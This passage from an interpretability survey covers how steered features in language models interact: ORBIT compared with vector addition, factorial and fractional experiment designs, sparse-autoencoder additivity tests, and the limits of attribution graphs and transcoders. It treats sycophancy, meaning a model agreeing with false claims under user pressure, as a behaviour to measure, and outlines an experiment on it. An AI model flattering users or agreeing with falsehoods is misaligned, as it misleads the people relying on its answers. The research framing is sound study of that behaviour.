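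Keeping the length fixed stops long vectors from dominating and the push from growing with each added trait. Opposed directions can still partly cancel in the target. But ORBIT acts at every layer, so if one trait is weakened at an early layer, its g grows and it can get more weight at later layers.

Separate rotations for each trait worked badly. In Llama 3.2 3B, the unsteered scores for empathy and sycophancy were 6.75 and 1.94 out of 10. Several variants of separate rotation raised empathy to at most 7.56 and left sycophancy at 2.00 or below, and some results depended on which trait came first. The single rotation in the shared subspace raised the scores to 8.75 and 3.44.

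The table compares addition with ORBIT on five traits, including humour, empathy and deception. Each cell gives the average score for addition, then for ORBIT. Without steering, the averages were between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Model | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.69 / 3.99 | 2.50 / 4.03 | 2.33 / 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.89 / 3.48 | 1.69 / 3.44 | 1.84 / 3.18 |
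| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.20 / 2.91 | 2.27 / 3.36 | 2.21 / 3.83 |

ORBIT kept text at least as coherent as addition did in nearly every case. Its gains were smaller on the five conversational tones, and with three tones it scored slightly below addition in two of the three models.

ORBIT was already ahead with one trait, where there is no second vector to interfere, so some of its advantage must come from something else, such as steering at every layer. In the two larger models, its lead grows with more traits, as we would expect if the method also reduces interference.

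ORBIT also has an optional boost, which adds a vector for each trait after the rotation. Across pairs of traits in Qwen, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost at its standard size. Most of the improvement in that test came from adding vectors, though the boost skips tokens that already show the trait.

### Preventing interference is different from measuring an interaction

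To test whether one feature's effect in the model depends on another, a researcher needs to apply the same intervention in every condition. ORBIT doesn't do this, because its push for one trait depends on which other traits are selected and on where the activation already points. An interaction calculated from its scores could therefore come from the steering method instead of the model. Vectors learned after earlier ones are in place have the same problem. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants two traits at once and can use any method that produces both.

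Plain addition suits this purpose better, despite its worse results, because vector b stays the same whether or not a is present. But a drop in a trait when a second vector is added doesn't by itself establish an interaction. Subbiah and colleagues don't report how each vector alone affects the other style, so the losses they report could be cross-effects, as in the warmth example, interactions, or both.

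The angle between two vectors isn't enough to tell whether their effects add up either. The warmth and sycophancy vectors interfered badly but showed almost no interaction, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal and persona directions in Mistral-7B were nearly perpendicular and interacted strongly.

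## How can factorial steering measure interactions?

A factorial experiment covers every combination of the factors under study. In *factorial steering*, the factors are features. The researcher chooses a few features and some steering levels for each, then runs all the combinations on the same prompts, keeping each intervention identical wherever it appears. Bosco and Srinivasan's four-condition test of refusal and persona is the smallest possible version. Larger versions can separate the interactions among many features, but they need much more data than a single-feature study.

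### Choosing the combinations and fitting the model

Each feature usually gets two levels, so k features give 2ᵏ combinations, or *cells*. Three features give eight cells. If A, B and C are each +1 when the feature is on and −1 when it is off, the researcher can fit

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃C + b₁₂AB + b₁₃AC + b₂₃BC + b₁₂₃ABC

where Y is the behaviour score. The coefficient b₁ is half the *averaged effect* of A, which is the change in Y from turning A on, averaged over all the settings of B and C. The coefficient b₁₂ is a quarter of the interaction between A and B, averaged over the settings of C. The last term is a three-way interaction: it is nonzero if the interaction between A and B depends on C.

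An averaged effect can differ a lot from the effect a single-feature study would report. In the programming test by Jadhav and colleagues, asking GPT-4o-mini for its answer in JSON, a structured data format, raised the solve rate from 73.8% to 79.3% when the prompt contained no persona or urgent language. Averaged over all the personas and levels of urgency, the same request lowered the solve rate from 78.1% to 75.4%. The first result is correct for prompts with neither feature, but it would mislead a developer whose prompts always include a persona and a deadline.

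The factorial design also uses data efficiently, because every reply contributes to every estimate. In a balanced experiment with eight cells, half the replies have A on, half have B on and half have C on, so each averaged effect is about as precise as it would be if the researcher had used all the replies to test that feature alone.

### Why interactions need more data

Suppose that the researcher collects N replies, divided equally among the four combinations of A and B, and that scores within each cell have standard deviation σ. The averaged effect of A compares two halves of the data, while the interaction combines four quarters:

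standard error of the averaged effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the averaged effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the averaged effect, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the same ratio for the averaged effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so measuring the interaction with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

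For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, σ is about 50 percentage points. With 400 replies, the standard error is 5 points for an averaged effect and 10 for an interaction. A 20-point effect would be clear, at four standard errors, but a 10-point interaction would equal only one. Measuring that interaction to four standard errors would take 16 times as many replies, or 6,400.

A small experiment can also badly exaggerate the size of an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, considers an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an averaged effect and a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When the interaction reaches statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. Researchers who test many pairs of features in small samples and publish the significant ones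 would therefore report interactions that mostly shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the averaged effect. If they are equal, the factor is 4. If the interaction is twice the averaged effect, as in a conjunction where A does nothing when B is off, no extra data are needed. In the flattery example with rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, A's averaged effect is 40 points and the interaction is 80. A modest experiment can therefore find a strong gate, but measuring small departures from additivity takes a lot of data.

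Each further order of interaction doubles the standard error, to 8σ/√N for a three-way interaction. Running the same prompts in every cell reduces the error, because differences between prompts largely cancel. Sampling more replies to the same prompt helps less than adding new prompts, because replies to one prompt tend to be similar.

### Running only some of the combinations

The number of cells doubles with every added feature. A *fractional factorial design* runs only a balanced selection of the cells, but some effects can then no longer be told apart. Statisticians call this *aliasing*.

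Suppose that a model flatters 90% of the time when A and B are both on and 10% of the time otherwise, and that C does nothing. To save effort, the researcher runs only the four cells in which the product of A, B and C is +1:

| Features on | Flattery |
|---|---|
| A only | 10% |
| B only | 10% |
| C only | 10% |
| A, B and C | 90% |

Flattery averages 50% with C on and 10% with C off, so C appears to raise it by 40 points. But in these four cells, C is on exactly when A and B are at the same level, so we can't separate the effect of C from the interaction between A and B. Collecting more replies in the same cells would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

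With more features, the researcher can choose a fraction that confuses the effects of interest only with effects likely to be small. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this with five changes to the design and training of a small language model, labelled G, M, S, E and H. Switching each change on or off gives 32 combinations. Sengupta ran the 16 for which the product of all five codes is +1, each with two random seeds. This design, called resolution V, separates all the single effects and pairs from one another, but it confuses each single effect with a four-way interaction and each pair with a three-way one. For example, the effect of G is mixed with the interaction of M, S, E and H, and the pair GM is mixed with the triple SEH.

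These were training choices, not features, but the results show what a factorial design can reveal. G, a gate on the output of the attention step, reduced prediction loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the plain model, but it made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. The largest gains mostly combined. The interaction estimates from the two seeds correlated at 0.94, so they were not just noise.

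Changes that mostly combine can still have an important interaction. The largest one in the study was between M, a different optimiser, and H, a replacement for most of the attention layers. If the three-way interaction mixed with it is negligible, H improved the loss by about 0.049 without M but only 0.024 with M. That interaction is small compared with the largest gain in the study (0.098), but it halves the benefit of H.

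A fractional factorial design tests fewer combinations of features than a full one. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) shows that this doesn't improve estimated precision on average when the total number of observations, here replies, is fixed. Each combination tested gets more replies, but it also has more weight in the estimate, and the two effects cancel.

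Setting up a new combination in steering takes almost no work, because the researcher only changes which vectors to add. Most of the work is generating and scoring replies. A researcher with a budget of 3,200 replies can therefore avoid the aliasing by collecting 100 for each of 32 combinations instead of 200 for each of 16. Sengupta's 16 combinations, each run twice, took as many training runs as all 32 run once, although the repeats did provide a direct measure of noise.

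### Random subsets of 16 features

Turning each of 16 features on or off gives 65,536 combinations, too many to run for every prompt. Researchers can instead draw combinations at random. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) studied this approach in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, for experiments in which each cell in a dish receives a random set of genetic changes. They proved that including each change with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any chosen order. At that probability, all four on-off combinations of every pair appear about equally often.

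Ma and colleagues used this approach in the most complete factorial study of SAE features so far. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They then drew 384 random subsets S. For each subset, they left the features in S alone and subtracted the contributions of the rest:

h(S) = h − (sum of fᵢdᵢ over the selected features not in S)

Here h is the original activation, fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers then run the rest of the model from h(S) and record a behaviour score g(S), such as the model's score for the correct form of a verb minus its score for the incorrect form.

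They fitted two models to 256 of the subsets and tested them on the other 128. The additive model has 17 parameters, a constant and one coefficient for each of the 16 features. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of features, for a total of 137 parameters.

Their measure of interaction is the *SAE Additivity Residual* (SAR). It is the share of the variation in the behaviour score that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained:

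SARᵣ = mean[(g(S) − aᵣ(S))²] / variance of g(S)

where aᵣ is the best-fitting model with interactions among at most r features. SAR₁ is the share that single-feature effects leave unexplained, and SAR₂ is the share that remains after adding pairs. A SAR₁ of 0.05 means that single-feature effects explain 95% of the variation.

A low SAR₁ does not rule out strong interactions, as the flattery conjunction shows:

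| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Best additive fit | −10% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Each of the additive model's predictions is wrong by 20 points, so the mean squared error is 400. The variance of the actual rates is 1,200, so SAR₁ is one third. The additive model therefore explains two thirds of the variation, even though neither feature has any effect alone. It also correctly ranks the "both" condition above the other three. If the same two features were among 16 and all the other effects were additive, SAR₁ could be very small.

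### Mostly additive when removing features

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, for a total of 18 settings. In the main comparison, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across settings, so single-feature effects explained more than 90% of the variation in a typical prompt in every setting.

They also measured how well each model ranked the test subsets, using a rank correlation for which 1 is a perfect ordering. The average over the 18 settings was 0.978 for the additive model, which uses only single-feature effects, and 0.996 for the pairwise model, which did better in all 18. When the researchers used each model to pick the subset with the highest score, the additive model's choice fell short of the best by 2.7% of the full range of scores, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model.

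A model with 137 coefficients might do better simply because it is more flexible. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The pairwise model ranked subsets better than the triples model in all 18 settings, so the pairs carry real information.

These results come from fairly late layers, where less of the model's computation remains. Interactions were usually larger in earlier layers, with SAR₁ falling with depth in eight of nine comparisons. For recalling facts in Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.28 at layer 8 to 0.09 at layer 27. Researchers often steer behaviour in early or middle layers, and Buchan added a sycophancy direction at layer 8 of a closely related Llama model. The late-layer figures therefore probably understate how much features interact in the layers where much steering takes place.

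None of the six tasks, which include recalling a fact and comparing numbers, is a safety behaviour. Each depends on a single next token, whereas flattery or deception usually develops over a whole reply.

Removing an active feature takes it from its natural level to zero, while steering often pushes a feature far beyond any level it would normally reach. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. Smaller changes were closer to additive, so we should expect large ones to be less so. Their design also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, so it could not detect a dormant backup like the ones in GPT-2 small, or an interaction with a refusal feature on a harmless request.

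### Less additive when steering with added features

Ma and colleagues also ran a steering test that added features instead of removing them. They took 16 features that an earlier study had linked to correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. They added each feature at its own layer of Llama 3.1 8B and at a fixed strength. They tried 1,024 random combinations, fitted the models to half of them, and predicted accuracy on 1,400 questions for the other half.

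| | Single-feature effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of subsets, average of 18 removal settings | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Ranking of steering combinations, MMLU-Pro | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Variation left unexplained, MMLU-Pro | 64% | 39% |

The features' separate effects were now a poor guide to which combination would work best. Accounting for pairs of features helped a lot, but more than a third of the variation remained unexplained.

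Adding pairs improved the ranking in ten of the benchmark's 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry, where it rose from 0.317 to 0.713. In law, it fell from 0.506 to 0.416. In five subjects, the pairwise model made larger errors on new combinations than the additive one. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the pairwise model, with 137 coefficients, may have overfitted to them.

The steering test may have found more interactions than the removal test for reasons other than amplifying features instead of removing them. It spread its features over 16 layers, so features in early layers could change what those in later layers acted on. It also used a different outcome, accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the right option gets the highest score. Thresholds like this produce interactions by themselves. The number of features may also matter, since SAR₁ in a smaller version of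 the test was 0.26 with six features and 0.78 with 16. Steering with the same features one layer at a time, and recording the model's score for the right option as well as its accuracy, would help separate these explanations.

### Are SAE features special?

The removal results might look additive because the rest of the model responds almost linearly to any modest change in that part of the activation. Any way of dividing up that part would then look additive, not just the division into SAE features.

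Ma and colleagues tested this by *rotating* the coordinates. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. If D is the matrix whose columns are the original contributions, the new columns are

D′ = DQ

where Q is a random rotation that leaves the sum of the columns unchanged. The mixtures cover the same part of the activation space and add up to the same total, but each contains some of every feature. The researchers then kept and removed random subsets of the mixtures exactly as before.

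The SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with mixtures. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.065 against 0.066 for comparing numbers in the same model.

This is good evidence that additivity depends on the choice of units, and that SAE features are better units than random mixtures. The test doesn't show that SAE features are the best units available, because random mixtures are a weak baseline. Removing some of them leaves every original feature at an unusual level, somewhere between absent and exaggerated, so any curvature in the response to one feature appears as an interaction between mixtures.

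### Factorial experiments on prompts

Researchers can apply the same designs to prompts, where they need no access to the model's activations. For each prompt that combined a format, a persona and urgent language, Jadhav and colleagues calculated

I = Y(all three) − [Y(none) + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency]

using the effect of each instruction alone. They call the result a three-way interaction, but it contains more than that. If two instructions clash and the third is irrelevant, the formula still gives a nonzero answer. In full, it equals

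I = I(format, persona) + I(format, urgency) + I(persona, urgency) + I(all three)

To isolate the last term, the researcher also has to subtract the three pairwise interactions, which requires the scores for prompts with exactly two instructions:

I(all three) = Y(FPU) − Y(FP) − Y(FU) − Y(PU) + Y(F) + Y(P) + Y(U) − Y(none)

GPT-4o-mini's 12.2-point shortfall came from combining JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The solve rate was the same, 73.2%, when a generic persona replaced the expert one. This hints that a clash between JSON and urgency may account for much of the shortfall. The experiment included the two-instruction prompts needed to separate the interaction terms and settle this. The shortfall is real either way, but it is easier to fix if only two of the instructions are responsible.

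In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a safety-relevant fact affects what a model does. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy permits uploading a file. They defined sensitivity as how much more often the model takes the action when it is safe than when it is unsafe. They tested all four combinations of two conditions: whether the prompt presented the decision as a checkpoint or let the task continue naturally, and whether the model could choose only between acting and stopping or could also choose other actions.

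| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Act or stop only | Other actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 41.1 points | 32.8 points |
| Natural continuation | 42.1 points | 9.7 points |

In one model, restricting the choice raised sensitivity by 8.3 points at a checkpoint and by 32.4 points in natural continuation, so the interaction was 8.3 − 32.4 = −24.1 points. In the other five models, the interaction was positive, between 12.1 and 28.0 points.

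An average can hide an interaction. Restricting Mistral Small's choice raised sensitivity by 9.7 points at a checkpoint but lowered it by 18.3 in natural continuation, which averages to a drop of only 4.3 points. Chen and colleagues calculated uncertainty using each pair of situations as the unit, because several replies to the same situation are not independent. Steering studies should do the same with prompts.

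### An experiment on agreeableness, pressure and sycophancy

Researchers can use existing tools to test whether agreeableness adds to sycophancy or controls when sycophancy appears. They could steer two directions, vary what the user says, and measure how often the model agrees with a false claim.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness direction | unchanged, added, replaced by a random direction of the same length |
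| Sycophancy direction | unchanged, added, removed, replaced by a random direction of the same length |
| User's follow-up | neutral line, pressure line |

This makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cells. The random directions show whether any second push would change the effect of the first, a control that Bosco and Srinivasan's test lacked.

The prompts for the agreeableness direction should contain no opinions to agree with and no flattery, or the direction may be another sycophancy direction. The contrast that Vennemeyer and colleagues used is suitable for sycophancy because it separates agreeing with false claims from agreeing with true ones. If the two directions are still similar, the researcher should also test each at double strength to see whether the joint result comes only from stronger steering. Giving the steered model a questionnaire like the one Shah and colleagues used would check whether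 the agreeableness direction makes it more agreeable.

The line that applies pressure should be compared with a neutral line of similar length, since any second message might change the answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses both a neutral line and no line as baselines. Using several wordings of one form of pressure is safer than inventing "weak" and "strong" levels. In tests of models that handle images as well as text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the form of pressure mattered more than its strength, and that simply stating the wrong answer worked better than appealing to authority.

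The researcher should also check that the lines apply the intended pressure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built 3,298 test messages from a 210-cell design that included seven kinds of pressure. When two AI judges examined a sample without seeing the labels, both detected the intended pressure in 76% of messages, but they agreed that it was the main pressure in only 23%. Comparing flattery with hostility in such data would partly mean comparing mixtures of the two.

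The model should answer each test question correctly when nobody suggests an answer. Its rate of agreement with false claims should start well away from 0% and 100%, so that steering can raise or lower it. Qwen 3 0.6B, one of the models that Shah and colleagues tested, would be unsuitable because it agreed with everything. Each of the 24 cells should include two versions of every question, one where the user's claim is false and one where it is true. If steering raises agreement with both, the model has become more agreeable in general, and only an additional rise for false claims counts as sycophancy.

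The researcher should choose the layer and steering strengths by steering one direction at a time on a separate set of questions. These settings should then stay the same in every cell. Moderate strengths are best because strong ones can break the text in some combinations and not others. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing pairs of features left most answers about recipes readable but ruined every answer about how an engine works. Someone also has to read samples from every cell, because an automatic detector detected no broken text in one condition where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

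The main comparison uses eight cells, in which each direction is either unchanged or added and the follow-up is either neutral or pressuring. With 400 questions, that gives 3,200 replies to false claims. If the rates are near 50%, the standard error of a two-way interaction is 4 × 50/√3,200, or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points. For the same chance of detection, a three-way interaction would have to be about 20 points, and a two-way interaction of 5 points would take 1,600 questions. Using the same questions in every cell should reduce these numbers somewhat. Running all 24 cells with both true and false claims would take 19,200 replies, about 15% of what Ong and colleagues generated for each model.

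A researcher who records the model's probabilities for the two answers, as well as its written reply, can report the interaction in both percentage points and log-odds. For written replies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a grader that takes into account whether the user's claim deserves agreement. It matched the majority of human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

The possible results are easy to tell apart if the researcher looks at the effect of agreeableness in three places:

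| If agreeableness... | Effect after a neutral line | Effect after pressure | Effect with the sycophancy direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds to sycophancy | present | about the same | about the same |
| matters only under pressure | near zero | large | still large under pressure |
| needs the sycophancy direction | present | present | near zero |

The last row has two possible explanations. Agreeableness may activate the sycophancy direction, which then changes the answer (a causal chain), or agreeableness may have an effect only when the sycophancy direction is already active (gating). To tell them apart, researchers can measure activity along the sycophancy direction in the cells where only agreeableness is steered. If activity doesn't rise there, that rules out the causal chain and makes gating the better explanation.

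## What do attribution graphs show about interactions, and what do they leave out?

A factorial experiment can include only a few features, so researchers first need some idea of which ones affect each other. An attribution graph can suggest candidates, because it shows which features raised or lowered which others on one prompt. But the graph is built so that contributions are added together, which means the arrows alone can't show that two features interact.

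### How researchers build a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-step method used to make the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method extends the transcoder graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues.

A feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so its influence is hard to trace through an MLP. The researchers therefore replace the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is trained to imitate all of them together. Each transcoder feature takes input at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A feature's activity equals its input when that input is above a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

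Transcoders imitate the original MLPs only roughly. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the model predicted the same next token as before on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

For the prompt under study, the researchers calculate the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's output, then add it back as a constant called an error node.

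To freeze attention and normalisation for a given prompt, researchers record how much each attention head reads from each token and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, then hold both fixed. The resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

**Calculate the edges.** An edge is the contribution of a source feature s to the input of a target feature t:

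A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activity on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of this activity adds to the target's input. The weight is

w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ of d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t)

where d(s, ℓ) is the direction that the source adds at layer ℓ, e(t) is the direction along which the target reads its input, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes every route from layer ℓ to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's.

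In the earlier rectifier example, a danger feature d raises a refusal unit r and an innocent-context feature k lowers it. Suppose d has activity 5 and weight 2, while k has activity 3 and weight −2. The edge from d is then 5 × 2 = +10, and the edge from k is 3 × (−2) = −6. If r has no other input and a threshold of zero, its activity is 4.

Tokens and error nodes can also be sources, and the scores for possible next tokens can be targets.

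**Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix and E is the identity matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (E − M)⁻¹ − E

The researchers keep the nodes and edges in each attribution graph that most influence the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

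### Two meanings of "interaction"

Researchers who build these graphs often call any edge an interaction between two features, a looser use of the word than in a factorial experiment. The edge of −6 shows that k lowered r on this prompt, but not that k would have no effect if d were absent.

An edge can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing even a single feature. The edge from d to r is +10, but removing d lowers r by only 4, because r starts at 4 and can't go below zero.

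Thresholds can also hide a conjunction. Suppose that two targets each receive +6 from feature A and +6 from feature B, but have different thresholds:

| Target's activity | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Threshold of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | +12 |

On a prompt where both features are on, the two graphs are identical, with two edges of +6 and a target activity of 12, even though the first target adds its inputs and the second is active only when both are on. A researcher could use the transcoder's thresholds to predict the target's activity in all four conditions, but the predictions would be about the transcoder, which may not work like the original model.

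### A conjunction in addition

In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", some features work like entries in an addition table. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it feeds features for sums that end in 5. The edges into this feature can't show that it needs both digits. Ameisen and colleagues found this with a factorial experiment on the prompt, recording the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

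They then reversed the sign of the features for one final digit at a time. Each change suppressed the table entry and the features that depend on it, while the separate pathway that estimates the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 when they suppressed the features for 6 and 91 when they suppressed the features for 9.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such conjunctions. Suppose that a feature receives separate contributions from the two numbers and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs must satisfy

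input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be a feature for "the sum is 5". Features for particular combinations have to come first. A graph made entirely of linear edges can therefore describe a computation full of interactions, all of them produced by the thresholds.

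### What is missing from a graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and they still capture only a small part of what the model does. Other groups have since re-implemented the method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

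An attribution graph normally includes only active features. This is a serious omission for anyone studying suppression, because a feature that is completely suppressed doesn't appear in the graph. Researchers compared prompts about a real Michael and a made-up one to find the "can't answer" features that a known name suppresses, but this method works only if somebody thinks of a suitable comparison. Backup features would also be missing if they were inactive on the prompt, like the dormant backup heads in GPT-2 small.

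Combining many prompts doesn't easily solve this. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated prompt-independent weights between features, but many of the largest weights connected features that were never active together. To remove these, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. This adjustment also hides strong suppression, because a feature that reliably turns another off is rarely active alongside it.

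Error nodes leave a different gap because they send input to features but have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace what caused them. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features. If two features interact through the part of the model that the transcoder fails to capture, the result appears in the graph as a constant.

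Each graph also describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate further away. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so an interaction between two features on one prompt may involve a different pair on another.

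An attribution graph normally explains the score of one next token, which may have little to do with the behaviour of interest. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that explain a probe's score instead. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the probe score at 101.8. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the features found only in the probe's graph had almost no effect on the probe score.

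### How well graphs predict interventions

The replacement model may produce the right activations by a different mechanism, a problem called *mechanistic unfaithfulness*. Ameisen and colleagues tested for it by ablating each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording the activity of later features. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This is good evidence that the graphs capture information about the effects of single features, but it doesn't show whether those effects sum when several features are ablated together.

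The replacement model also matches the original less closely as the effects of a change pass through more layers. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over the following layers. Claims about long chains of features are therefore less reliable than claims about short ones.

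Some intervention tests are almost certain to confirm the graph. The usual intervention freezes attention and fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers. Within that range, changing a source changes its target by the weight of the edge between them, because the same linear calculation produces both numbers. If a researcher changed two sources this way, their contributions to the target's input would add up whether or not they do in the original model. The informative measurements are those taken after the fixed range, especially of the model's output.

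### Adding attention to the graph

Freezing attention can remove the most important part of an explanation. For example, when a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. They use SAEs to write the activations at the current token (the query) and an earlier token (the key) as sums of features. A head's score for the earlier token then becomes

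score = sum over all pairs i, j of qᵢ kⱼ mᵢⱼ + terms for constants and SAE errors

where qᵢ is the activity of feature i at the current token, kⱼ is the activity of feature j at the earlier one, and mᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights and the two features' directions.

Each term in this sum is an interaction in the factorial sense. If qᵢ is 2, kⱼ is 3 and mᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is off, the pair adds nothing, so I = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. The constants can weaken this dependence. For example, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, some heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features whatever the current token is, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice.

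In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only from the attention calculation in selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They needed to change fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. This suggests that some heads normally compensate for others, and that freezing attention also hides this redundancy.

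In another example, the answer depends on whether two facts fit together. When the prompt asks whether a banana is yellow, "yellow" and "banana" features jointly raise the scores of one set of heads, which leads to the answer "Yes". When the prompt says "red" instead, the "red" and "banana" features jointly raise the scores of a different set, which leads to "No". In the yellow prompt, the researchers increased a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the input to these heads, and the answer changed to "No". They report only the combined effect of the two changes, so the size of any interaction between them is unknown.

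The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention, because the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. If there is only one other token, a token with a score of 3 gets about 95% of the attention when the other's score is 0, but 50% when the other's score is also 3. Researchers still have to look by hand for the other tokens that matter. Using SAEs makes the heads' contributions easier to separate, but the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt.

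### Transcoders can hide conjunctions or invent them

A more basic problem is that a transcoder can skip a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, shows this with a small network whose workings are known. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and has to detect when both a ≠ b and c ≠ d.

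The LessWrong post on the same work gives the details. In the first layer, two units, e and f, detect the two ways in which a and b can differ, and two more, g and h, do the same for c and d. The second layer has one unit:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum e + f is 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise. Likewise, g + h is 1 when c and d differ and 0 otherwise. The unit is therefore a conjunction of two intermediate results.

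The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second. It learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that should give a positive answer. Those features write the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show a single step, with no sign that the network combines two intermediate results. A transcoder trained separately for each layer recovered the second step.

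The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on how many features are active and on the combined length of the directions each one writes. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write a direction of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. One early feature that writes to many layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a series of features that follows the real steps.

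The evidence from language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model recites a software licence. The per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation.

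The steering result favours the first account, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the post acknowledges that the separate transcoders might introduce structure that the model doesn't have. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary language.

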